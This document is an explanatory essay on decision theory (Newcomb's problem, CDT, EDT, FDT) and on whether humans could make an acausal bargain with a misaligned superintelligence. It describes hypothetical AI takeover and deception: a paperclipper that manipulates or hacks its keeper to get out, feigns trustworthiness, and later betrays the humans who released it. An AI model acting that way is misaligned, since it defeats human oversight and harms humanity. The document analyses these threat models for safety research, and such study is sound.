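# Whether humans too weak to simulate a superintelligence can still make their choices depend on its decision

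## The proposed bargain and the decision theory behind it

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at reasoning and planning. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its makers wanted it to have. The standard example is the paperclipper, which values only the number of paperclips (or some other arbitrary object) in the universe. A paperclipper in control of the Earth could turn the planet into paperclips. Some people nevertheless hope that it would leave humanity alive, or give humans a share of what it controls, as its side of a bargain that nobody negotiated. In the hoped-for bargain, humans predict what the AI will choose and act on the prediction, and the AI keeps its side because an AI that would do so gets better treatment from the humans predicting it.

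Such an arrangement is usually called acausal trade, because what one side gives does not physically cause the favour it gets in return. In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that humans cannot strike such a bargain with a superintelligence, because their guesses about it would be the same whatever it was going to decide. Both the hope and the objection come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and particularly from an old dispute about how to act when someone has already predicted the act.

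### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives these payoffs:

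| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The only argument for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more in each column. The argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers mostly end up in the left column and two-boxers in the right. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%. At that accuracy, one-boxers collect $990,000 on average and two-boxers $11,000.

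The predictor can be far worse than that. Let p be the probability that she predicts correctly, whichever way the agent chooses. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000 on average. Two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000, for the times she wrongly expected one-boxing, plus the certain $1,000. One-boxing comes out ahead when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which simplifies to 2p − 1 > 0.001, or p > 0.5005. Anyone who accepts this way of reckoning should take one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general rule: if r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, accuracy has to exceed (1 + r)/2.

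Lewis's "accuracy" is the average of two figures, the predictor's accuracy for agents who take the thousand and her accuracy for agents who decline it. Suppose she fills the opaque box for 99 people in every 100, picked at random. She is then right about 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers. In a town full of one-boxers she would be right 99% of the time, but her average is still 50%, and the agent should take both boxes. The agent needs to know how much likelier a full box is if it one-boxes than if it two-boxes. With the standard prizes, one-boxing is the better choice only if that difference is more than one part in a thousand.

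### Three theories of choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best effects. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because nothing it does now can change the contents of a box that somebody packed yesterday. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is the best news about the world, so correlation can matter even without causation. An EDT agent takes only one box, because doing so is excellent news about what is inside it.

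Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of views on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that output is computed. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) illustrates the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both compute 123 × 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Mars display knows what the Venus display shows, though no signal has passed between them. A predictor who accurately models the agent is in effect using the second calculator. An LDT agent therefore treats her prediction as varying with its own decision, and takes one box.

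Dai had reached a similar view slightly earlier, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent treats the world as a program that runs the agent's code, perhaps in several places, and picks the output that leads to the best outcome for the whole program. That proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) belongs to the same family.

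So far EDT and LDT agree. They disagree about a case called the smoking lesion, in which an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The standard EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, and so of cancer. CDT and LDT agents smoke. The lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning, so a different decision would not change it.

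Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the link that a predictor has to a decision and that a lesion lacks. In the bargain with an AI, the human's choice depends on the AI's decision in this sense if a different decision would have meant a different choice, through prediction rather than physical causation. They hold that an imperfect model weakens this dependence but does not eliminate it. But they concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about a fixed procedure giving an output other than the one it does give. LDT therefore has no settled test for when a rough, partial predictor counts, which is awkward because humans could at best be predictors of that kind.

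Philosophers still disagree about which of these theories is right. Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and Lewis would have taken the thousand no matter how good the predictor was.

### Copies and rocks

The prisoner's dilemma raises the same issue in a form closer to a trade, because each party wants something from the other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. In the one-shot version, a betrayed player has no later round in which to retaliate. Humans would likewise be unable to retaliate once a superintelligence had taken over.

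In Yudkowsky and Soares's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose first that the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, reasoning in a separate room. A CDT agent defects because its move has no effect on the copy's. The copy also defects, and each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because its cooperation is good evidence that the copy will cooperate too. An LDT agent also cooperates, because the same procedure is running in both rooms, so either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000.

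If the agent plays against a cooperate-rock instead of its copy, a player that cooperates whatever its opponent does, cooperating earns $1,000,000 and defecting earns $1,001,000. All three theories recommend defection because the agent's move gives no evidence about the rock's move and has no effect on it, and the rock computes nothing that could match the agent's reasoning.

| | Newcomb's problem | Against an exact copy | Against a cooperate-rock | Smoking lesion |
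|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | defect | defect | smoke |
| EDT | one box | cooperate | defect | refrain |
| LDT | one box | cooperate | defect | smoke |

As an exception, an LDT agent might cooperate with a rock if it expected to deal mostly with onlookers who would punish it for exploiting rocks. LDT agents cooperate when doing so gets them more of what they want, which for a paperclipper is paperclips, and not out of kindness to one another or anyone else.

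Lewis pointed out that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, with each player's choice serving as the "prediction" of the other's. He added that the other player could be a very poor replica and still meet the 50.05% accuracy threshold. If that carries over to AI, a human might be able to predict a superintelligence well enough with an average accuracy only slightly above chance, provided the stakes are lopsided enough.

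### The release form and the rescue form

People have proposed two forms of the bargain. In both, the AI takes the role of the chooser in Newcomb's problem, and humans take the role of the predictor.

In the release form, humans decide whether to build an AI, or let it out of confinement, according to whether it would later share resources with them. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a closely analogous case, due to the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent would see anything to gain by paying. The driver can tell this in advance and leaves them both behind. An LDT agent would pay, so it gets the lift. In the release form, the AI is the hitchhiker,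 release is the lift, and a share of the universe is the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the AI case in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their scenario, a reckless developer is two months from finishing a rival superintelligence that would destroy both the AI and humanity, so both sides gain if humans release the AI and it keeps its word. They still expect the deal to fail, because humans could not distinguish an AI that would keep its promise after becoming a superintelligence from one that was lying or mistaken about what it would later do.

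In the rescue form of the trade, the humans act from a different world, one where they succeeded at alignment and so have a superintelligence that shares their goals. They reward AIs that would have spared humans in the worlds where the AIs won. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and proposes a reward of several planets for each Earth left alone.

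The bargain is appealing for the same reason as insurance, as an example in the post *Even if we lose, we win* shows. Alice and Bob have $10 each, and a coin toss will give one of them another $10. Both value money logarithmically, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and the gamble is worth the same to them as a certain $14.14. If they agree that the winner will hand over half the prize, each is certain to have $15. Now suppose the two parties are humanity and a paperclipper, and alignment succeeds in 10% of worlds. By the same logic, whichever wins would give humans 10% of its universe and the paperclipper 90%, so humans would get something in every world. One reader objected that this only redistributes good without creating more. The post's author agreed, but replied that insurance also lowers expected money while raising expected utility. The argument requires an AI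 with diminishing returns. An AI that valued every paperclip equally would have no use for insurance and would want better terms.

### What the human side has to do

Both forms fail if the humans act as a cooperate-rock, because the AI has a reason to honor the bargain only if the humans would have acted differently had it decided differently. Suppose they release an AI because a competitor is close behind, or because it seems on balance about as trustworthy as the next one. An AI that would betray them is then released just as surely as one that would honor the bargain, and it keeps everything. In the rescue form, suppose the winners reward every AI they can think of, or choose which to reward based on a guess that would have been the same whether the AI killed humans or protected them. The AI then gives up a planet by sparing the Earth and gets nothing in return.

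The gap in ability makes this hard to arrange. The surest way to learn what an agent will decide is faithful simulation, running a copy of it in enough detail to reproduce its decision. Humans cannot do this for a superintelligence in their heads or on any machine they would have before building one. Inspecting the current AI is not enough either, because the much more capable system it later becomes will decide whether to pay. An AI that does not intend to pay also has a strong incentive to look like one that does. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* compares the humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 to them if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. A dealer who can see that the buyer knows nothing about engines offers the broken cars, though the same dealer may be honest with a mechanic.

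The rescue form eases part of this difficulty, because the winners would have a superintelligence to do the predicting. *Even if we lose, we win* explicitly assumes that AIs can predict one another well enough to trade. But the winners would have to work out the decision of an AI that nobody in their world ever built. And if their superintelligence does all the predicting, the trade is really between two superintelligences, one of which acts on behalf of humans. People alive today can contribute by promising to reward the other one, before anyone can check whether it deserves the reward.

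The bargain could also fail because of the AI's own decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would drop CDT for future dilemmas but keep it for any already under way. A paperclipper that began with CDT might therefore never return a favour that humans did it before the rewrite. Soares's objection does not rely on this, because he assumes the AI has an ideal decision theory and argues that the problem lies with the humans.

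There are four proposals for how humans too weak to simulate a superintelligence could still make their choice depend on what it will actually decide. They might reason about the AI's general policy without running it, much as one can know that a chess champion will win without knowing the moves. They might predict how a whole class of AIs behaves and infer from that what the individual AI will do. They, or their successors, might simulate a weaker AI, one only just capable of taking over the world, instead of the superintelligence it would go on to build. Or they might rely on the AI to make itself legible, so that an observer can correctly see how it will decide. The reasoning is that an AI that really would keep its side of the bargain loses out if nobody can tell.

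## What it takes to instantiate another agent's decision procedure

Two people can make the same correct prediction about an AI, one by working through its reasoning and the other by looking up who made it. This difference doesn't matter under CDT, because the AI's later decision causes neither prediction. But an LDT agent treats a prediction as varying with its own decision only if the predictor has instantiated the agent's decision procedure, which means carrying out a computation that counts as the same procedure and so has the same output. Whether a predictor has done this depends almost entirely on what counts as the same procedure.

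Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function, and neither system depends on the other. For example, two calculators agree about a sum even if humans built one and aliens the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) extends this to agents that run the same decision algorithm.

A coincidence does not create this kind of dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the Parisian buyer had chosen a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink.

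### Five ways to predict a decision

Subjunctive dependence holds for a faithful simulation as clearly as it does for the calculators, provided that the copy receives the same inputs as the original. If the agent can tell whether it is being simulated, the copy and the original face different questions and may answer them differently.

A predictor who cannot run the whole agent may be able to solve a simplified version of its problem. She leaves out most of the detail and works out what someone with the agent's goals would choose. Her choice then depends on the agent's decision if the agent decides by solving that same simple problem, but not if the agent's choice depends on something she left out.

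She might instead prove a fact about the output. Anyone can tell from the last digits that 6288 + 1048 is even, without doing the sum. Under a strict reading of the definition, a person who does this is not computing the same function as a calculator that adds the two numbers. But the person's answer still depends on the sum, because there could be no valid proof that the sum was even if it were odd. Yudkowsky and Soares do not apply the definition strictly to their own predictor either. She may work from a mental model or notes on scratch paper, and they count her because she accurately represents the agent's decision function, though she does not literally implement it. A proof seems to qualify on the same terms.

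Many real predictions rest on a statistical correlate of the choice, such as a gene or a habit. Under FDT, these predictions do not depend on the choice, just as there is no dependence in the smoking lesion or pink calculator cases.

Finally, the predictor may have only a description that fits many agents. If she knows that a machine is a calculator, she can predict that it will display a number, but not which one. Her prediction depends only on what all the agents that fit the description have in common. If those shared features determine the decision, she can solve the simplified problem. Otherwise, she would make the same prediction about an agent that fits the description but does the opposite.

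### A procedure smaller than the agent

The simplified version matters most for the bargain because a weak predictor might manage it. Soares made a case for it in 2022, the same year he argued that humans could not strike the bargain.

Soares gives the example of an imaginary predictor called Omicron, the less gifted sister of the near-perfect predictor Omega. Omicron cannot work out what a given person would draw if handed a pencil, but she can easily work out that this person would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Her head contains the procedure the person applies to a simple choice about money, but not the whole person with all their memories and moods. Soares thinks the prediction needs only that procedure.

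Soares compares it to arithmetic. Someone checks on a calculator whether 7 divides 1331 and bets accordingly. Later, someone else uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, and dividing by 7 is one of the steps. This longer calculation contains the short one that determined the bet, though it would be odd to say that the longer one was itself responsible. Soares similarly sees an agent as a long calculation that contains a short one, and he thinks only the short one has to appear in the predictor.

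This also explains why people can coordinate on some things and not on others. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Two strangers who recognise the game can go through the same few steps and reach the same choice. If they each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same one, they would probably draw different pictures, because the drawings would depend on everything that makes them different people.

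Soares also gives a way to count imperfect predictors. Suppose that there is a 95% chance that the predictor reasons correctly about the agent, and that otherwise she makes a mistake that is equally likely to push her either way. She will be right 97.5% of the time, since half her mistakes land on the right answer by luck. In general, if q is the chance that she reasons correctly, her accuracy is

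q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

Lewis's threshold was (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so his rule amounts to q > r, where q is how often the predictor reasons correctly about the agent. With the standard prizes, the predictor only has to do so one time in a thousand and can toss a coin the rest of the time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith told Soares that what matters is whether the prediction was sensitive to the choice, so being right by a coin toss does not count. Soares agreed, and he also accepted that some imperfect predictors do not divide neatly into a part that reasons correctly and a part that guesses.

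An agent partly determines how small its decision procedure is. It can reduce a problem to an abstract form, or it can let its latest train of thought influence the decision. Soares thinks that people who waver over Newcomb's problem are doing the latter, which makes their procedure much more specific to them and much harder to find anywhere else. A superintelligence could treat the question of whether to pay humans as a simple problem that a human could also solve. But if it brought in considerations that no human had thought of, the human would have solved a different problem.

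### When a simulation fades into a statistic

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that most predictors run anything like the agent's decision procedure. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that the predictor goes by nationality alone. She might instead rely on the agent's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour and count on the agent being tempted to take it. Each method could beat chance, and Newcomb's problem needs little more than that. But FDT would treat the match between prediction and choice as mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing, which was supposed to motivate FDT, never depended on the predictor's methods.

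Abram Demski, who defends this family of theories, replied that it is not so clear one should take one box against a predictor this crude. He added that a prediction based on nationality might still depend slightly on the choice of the person being predicted. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that shapes how they reason about the boxes. If one of them had decided differently, the rest of that 10% might have too, and the predictor's figures for Scots would then have been different. That difference might be too small to change what that person does.

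The example also gives EDT less support than it seems to. A Scot who knows that the predictor fills the box for every Scot already knows that the box is full. Taking only that box gives no further evidence about its contents, so EDT recommends taking both, just as FDT does. Nationality can only support one-boxing for people who are unsure of the predictor's rule or of their own nationality.

MacAskill's worry about borderline cases is harder to answer. Suppose that some physical condition, like the smoking lesion, makes people likely to take one box and also mechanically causes money to be put in it. An FDT agent takes both boxes. If a person instead checks for the condition and fills the box for anyone who has it, FDT's supporters would presumably want to take one box, since somebody is now making a prediction. But that person might barely understand what they are doing. One could also leave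 the person out and gradually make the physical condition more like a reasoning agent. At some point, a tiny physical change has to switch the right answer from two boxes to one.

Demski replies that every theory that compares expected values has switches like this. If one option is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse the recommendation. CDT's recommendation can also flip when the agent becomes slightly more confident about what causes what.

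This works if dependence comes in degrees. FDT's recommendation would then switch at q = 0.001, where the two options are worth the same. But if two systems either compute the same function or don't, the difference in value jumps. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 if they don't, and taking one box is better by $979,000 if they do and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow dependence to weaken as the predictor makes more errors, but they lack a measure of how close a lesion, or a person reading a medical chart, comes to computing the agent's function.

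MacAskill denies that there is any fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the minus sign marks negative numbers there too, the calculator does the sum and then reverses the sign, but if it marks positive numbers, the calculator runs the ordinary algorithm in a different notation. Nothing in the calculator itself determines which description is correct. A looser standard for what counts as a match doesn't help, because part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

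Demski agreed that a good account must avoid that last result, and that finding a good account is a serious difficulty. But he thinks that anyone who takes minds to be computations needs such facts anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. He also suggested that an agent's view of what varies with its decision could be subjective, as a Bayesian's probabilities are.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the dispute in June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which argues against treating a gene and a simulation differently. One predictor tests for a gene that matches two-boxing 99.9% of the time. Another runs a simulation that is also 99.9% accurate and is wrong about exactly the same people. FDT takes both boxes against the gene test but only one against the simulation, even though the two predictors always agree. If both send a signal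 to whoever fills the box, and the first signal to arrive decides, it hardly seems to matter which arrives first.

A defender of FDT can answthat the two methods agree about people as they are, but that if somebody decided differently, the simulation's result would change and the gene would not. FDT and EDT differ on whether that should matter to a person choosing boxes. If FDT is right, humans with a perfect record of predicting AIs could still give an LDT agent no reason to pay, if the record came from some telltale feature of the AIs and not from their reasoning.

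### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

Yudkowsky and Soares have no account of how to suppose that a fixed function gives a different output, and they regard this as a technical gap. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed their paper for a journal and published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), thinks the problem is more fundamental.

If the function returns "one box", then the statement that it returns "two boxes" is false in the same way that "there is a largest prime number" is false. Mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime only to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By the same reasoning, if FDT had recommended two boxes, the opaque box would have been empty and would also have held a million dollars. The agent's probabilities become inconsistent too, because it has to remain certain of the axioms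 of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out.

Schwarz also asks whether a function that had given a different answer to one problem would still have given the same answers to others. A human who solves a simplified version of an AI's problem relies on the simplified version's answer changing whenever the full version's does. FDT has no rule for when a change in one answer carries over to another.

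In one of his cases, a father's and child's decisions depend on each other merely because both use the same decision theory on the same problem, though neither predicts the other. The child is deciding whether to have children and knows that children would make their life miserable. Their father probably faced the same choice, and he followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, this person might never have been born, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells them to have children, and they end up worse off than a follower of CDT.

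Schwarz wonders why the agent should not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is an ordinary statement that could be true. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, works out a version of this idea, despite favouring CDT. "My decision algorithm" can mean one particular function or whichever function I happen to use. On the second reading, my algorithm could return something else, because I could have had a different algorithm. With this version, FDT agents still take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion case.

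An agent has to suppose the impossible only if it is certain which function it runs and would stay certain whatever that function returned. Hardly any human has that certainty, but Kocurek notes that an AI with access to its own source code might, and in the bargain the AI is the one that has to decide whether to pay. Kocurek thinks an agent can handle even this case by reinterpreting the terms of its supposition instead of picturing an impossible world, but leaves open how it should choose among the many possible reinterpretations.

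A simpler repair would have the agent ask what it would expect to find if it learned that its algorithm returned one answer or the other. Bentham's Bulldog points out that this turns FDT into a form of EDT. Learning that one's algorithm returns "smoke" is evidence of having the lesion, which is the result FDT was designed to avoid. Two other posts from 2026 defend FDT without solving this problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* leaves the question of impossible suppositions to people who know the research. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that FDT may be poorly defined and proposes a variant meant to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections.

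### Correlation as the standard

An agent using EDT doesn't need to know whether two systems compute the same function, only whether one agent's choice is evidence about the other's. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* is the fullest treatment of cooperation on this basis. It builds on a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised in 1983.

Twenty people who reason in similar ways each send in a letter, C or D. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. If everyone sends C, each gets $38, and if everyone sends D, each gets $5. Whatever the others do, an individual is $5 better off with D. But suppose each of the others is more likely to send C if I do, by some amount d. Under evidential decision theory, this is worth 19 × $2 × d = $38d to me, so I should send C if d is more than 5/38, about 13 percentage points. The players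 can have different memories and talents, so they don't have to be copies, but the correlation weakens gradually as the differences begin to affect their reasoning.

With more players, each correlation can be weaker. Oesterheld is interested in a universe so large that it contains vast numbers of agents who think about such problems. If my cooperating makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, I can expect ten million more cooperators. In the release form, only one human decides whether to release the AI, so the correlation with that human's decision has to be strong enough by itself.

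What an agent already knows can destroy the correlation between its choice and other agents' choices, which Oesterheld summarizes as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". In one of his examples, a player is about to post a C when a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting these games says that eighteen of the other nineteen players will send D. The player's choice then gives no evidence about what the others will do, so EDT switches to D. The same would happen if the postal worker had said that everyone else was sending C. Each player would like to have this information, but all of them are worse off if they all get it.

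Evidential decision theory (EDT) accepts a wide range of correlations, but this doesn't help when the bargain requires humans to release the AI before it does its part. By the time it must do so, the AI knows that humans released it, so its decision is no longer evidence about whether they would. An EDT agent refuses to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem for the same reason.

Oesterheld's remedy is to make the agent updateless, so that it does what it would have committed to before learning the facts. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails she asks for $100, and on heads she pays $10,000 if she predicts the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. An updateless EDT agent could likewise pay for its release, because it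 would still judge its choice by the evidence it had before anyone let it out.

The reasons for a choice also limit what the choice is evidence of. Someone who cooperates because of an argument about correlated decisions learns nothing from that choice about people who have never heard the argument or who dismiss it. If an AI cooperates because of its decision theory, its choice is evidence about humans whose choice responded to the same considerations, but not about humans who released the AI to meet a deadline. Oesterheld thinks the conditions for this kind of cooperation rarely hold between people on Earth, who usually have much better evidence about one another than their own choices.

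### A human predicting whether an AI will pay

The table covers the release form of the bargain, in which one human predicts whether one AI will pay. It shows whether the AI's decision is connected to the human's choice in the way each decision theory requires. The EDT column assumes that the AI is updateless or does not yet know whether it will get out.

| What the human relies on | Subjunctive dependence (FDT) | Correlation (EDT) |
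|---|---|---|
| A full run of the AI's later decision | Yes | Yes |
| The answer to a simplified version of its problem | Yes, if nothing left out would change the AI's answer | As far as the two answers tend to match |
| A proof that it will pay | Yes | Yes |
| A correlate, such as its training method | No | Only while the AI does not know its own training method |
| A description, such as "a paperclipper that uses LDT" | Only if every AI that fits would decide alike | Weak, and only if the AI is unsure what similar AIs do |

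Simulation and proof pass both tests, but they require the most from the human because each has to cover the later, far more capable version of the AI.

A human who predicts from the training method can predict well and still give the AI no reason to pay. Suppose there are equal numbers of AIs from methods A and B, 80% of those from A and 20% of those from B would pay, and the human releases only those from A. The human is right about 80% of the AIs. For an AI that did not know its own method, paying would be good news, because the chance that it came from A would be 80% if it paid and 20% if it didn't. But a superintelligence would presumably know how its makers trained it, and that alone determines whether it gets out, whatever it decides.

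When the human uses a simplified version of the AI's decision procedure, the result depends on what the human leaves out. The human might ask whether an LDT agent that wants paperclips would pay, given that its release depended on someone correctly expecting it to. It would, if the payment were not too large. But the real AI can also ask whether this particular human would have released it anyway. If so, the AI keeps everything, and the human has solved the wrong problem. Including this question in the simplified version is difficult because the human must then reason about an AI that is reasoning about the human. Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2009 about whether a weaker player could do this, and work on proof-based cooperation has since produced formal cases in which programs do.

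The AI may also have its own standard for what counts as a match. One reader of Soares's argument against the bargain suggested that this standard is a free parameter of an agent's design, like its goals or its prior probabilities. One agent might see itself as correlated with anything that reasons even roughly according to LDT, and another only with near-perfect copies of its own code. The reader suspected, without much confidence, that either agent could reflect on its standard and be content with it. Demski similarly suggested that these judgements are subjective.

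If that is right, humans cannot settle whether they have done enough to earn a payment by arguing about the correct decision theory, because the AI will apply its own standard. A generous standard might not help them either. The reader thought that human choices might influence an AI that saw correlations everywhere, but in ways that nobody could steer, much like shuffling a deck that was already in random order. To make use of a generous standard, humans would also have to predict that the AI had one.

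## Soares's argument that a human guess is not sensitive to the AI's choice

Soares's 2022 argument depends on how a human would in practice decide whether to release an AI, so it doesn't need a settled test for when two minds run the same procedure.

Soares begins with a parable about Omicron, Omega's less gifted sister, who this time makes no prediction. She puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, then tells an LDT agent that it may take either or both and that she has already chosen whether to fill the first. The agent takes both. A CDT agent watching is astonished, because it thought LDT agents took one box. An LDT agent leaves the $1,000 only if doing so makes the $1,000,000 more likely to be there. Omicron filled the first box without considering what the agent would do, so the agent would lose $1,000 by leaving the second.

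The argument about AI runs the same way:

1. An LDT agent cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants.
2. Paying humans gets a paperclipper more paperclips only if they would have been less likely to release it had it been going to betray them.
3. Humans who release an AI on a general impression would have released a traitor too.
4. So betrayal costs the AI nothing, and it keeps everything.

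Most of the weight rests on the claim about general impressions, which Soares supports with an example.

### A release that looks like a good bet

Soares imagines a person who alone decides whether to release a confined paperclipper. He thinks this is already generous to the humans, because he expects a real superintelligence to hack or manipulate its way past its keeper, and a real organisation to release it anyway because a competitor is close behind. If neither happens, the keeper reads the code without fully understanding it, and understands even less about the mind that the AI will later build. The AI looks more or less like an LDT agent, so the keeper puts the chance that it will hand over half the universe at 50%. The expected share is then 25% of the universe, which is more than the keeper hopes to get from the next AI that somebody builds, so the keeper lets it out.

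Much later, when the AI has taken all the resources it can reach, it considers whether to give the keeper half the universe as agreed. It can see that the keeper was guessing, and would have made the same guess whether or not the AI was going to betray them. The AI is already out, and betrayal would let it keep the whole universe instead of half.

The keeper's mistake was to give the AI a 50% chance of paying, as if its later choice were a coin that had already been tossed. The AI considers how it got out when it chooses, and an AI that got out on a guess has no reason to pay. The right probability was close to zero, and so was the expected share. Being correct that the AI follows LDT does not help the keeper, because an LDT agent pays people who can tell whether it will pay and betrays people who can't.

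The keeper could refuse to release anything, but in Soares's story the next AI then kills everyone.

### How much a partly sensitive human could ask for

Soares's example is all or nothing, since the keeper has no sensitivity at all. A toy calculation, which is an illustration and not part of his argument, extends it to humans who have some. Let r1 be the probability that they release the AI if it would pay, r0 the probability that they release it if it would betray them, and s the share of the universe it would pay. Suppose that the AI values every part of the universe equally and gets nothing if it stays confined. Paying is then worth r1(1 − s) to it, and betrayal is worth r0. It does better by paying only if

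r1(1 − s) > r0

so the share has to be smaller than

1 − r0/r1

| Release if it would pay (r1) | Release if it would betray (r0) | Upper limit on the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | nothing |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | about 99% |

The keeper in Soares's example is in the top row. To get half the universe, humans have to be at least twice as likely to release the AI if it would give them that half as if it would betray them. Being more reluctant to release any AI does not help by itself, because it lowers both probabilities without changing their ratio.

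The bottom row shows the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, who detects lies with 99% accuracy. She asks for $1,000 to save a life the hitchhiker values at $1,000,000, which is 0.1% of that value. An LDT hitchhiker would have agreed to pay almost $990,000. The keeper asks for far more than the driver and is far worse at detecting lies.

In Newcomb's problem, a difference of one part in a thousand between the two probabilities was enough to justify taking only one box, however small the probabilities were, because the agent gives up the thousand dollars whether or not that box is full. In the release form, the AI gives something up only if it gets out, so the ratio of the probabilities matters instead of their difference.

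In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) use a model with a closely related condition to explain why so many people cooperate in anonymous, one-shot games where defecting pays better. In the model, a player intends to cooperate and thinks the other player will cooperate with probability β. The player also thinks that, with probability α, the other player would detect a switch to defection, perhaps from visible guilt, and defect too. Switching therefore lowers the probability that the other player cooperates from β to (1 − α)β. If cooperating costs c and the other player's cooperation brings a benefit b, cooperating is worth βb − c and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb. The player should cooperate if αβb ≥ c.

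In the release form, r1 is β and r0 is (1 − α)β, so 1 − r0/r1 equals α. The most humans could ask for is therefore α, the probability that they would notice a planned betrayal and refuse because of it.

Only the player's beliefs matter in this model, whether or not they are accurate. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people get used to others reading them in everyday life and still expect this in the laboratory, where nobody can see them. So a person might keep a bargain because they mistakenly feel that somebody would notice if they broke it. A superintelligence would presumably estimate α much more accurately, and it could do so after its release, when it could study what the humans had looked at and missed.

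### Two probabilities for the same AI

In the formula, r1 and r0 are the probabilities that a particular AI is released if it decides to pay and if it decides not to. In the earlier example of the two training methods, any particular AI from method A gets out whatever it decides, so both probabilities are 1 and the limit is zero. The human in that example releases 80% of the payers and 20% of the traitors, but these are release rates for two groups of AIs, and using them as r1 and r0 would wrongly give a limit of 75%.

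Soares accepts that people who inspected the code of many AIs would probably approve aligned ones more often than misaligned ones. But he says this is no reason for a paperclipper to give humans anything in return for approval. It would have a reason only if the humans' decision about its own code depended on what that code would lead it to do.

The formal version of FDT gives both probabilities a precise meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a graph of what depends on what, with one node for the output of the agent's own decision function. The agent sets that node to "pay", recalculates everything that depends on it, and works out the expected utility. It then does the same for "betray" and picks the action with the higher expected utility. The probability of release is r1 in the first calculation and r0 in the second. If no path leads from the node to the human's choice, r1 and r0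 are equal. The theory does not explain how to draw the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

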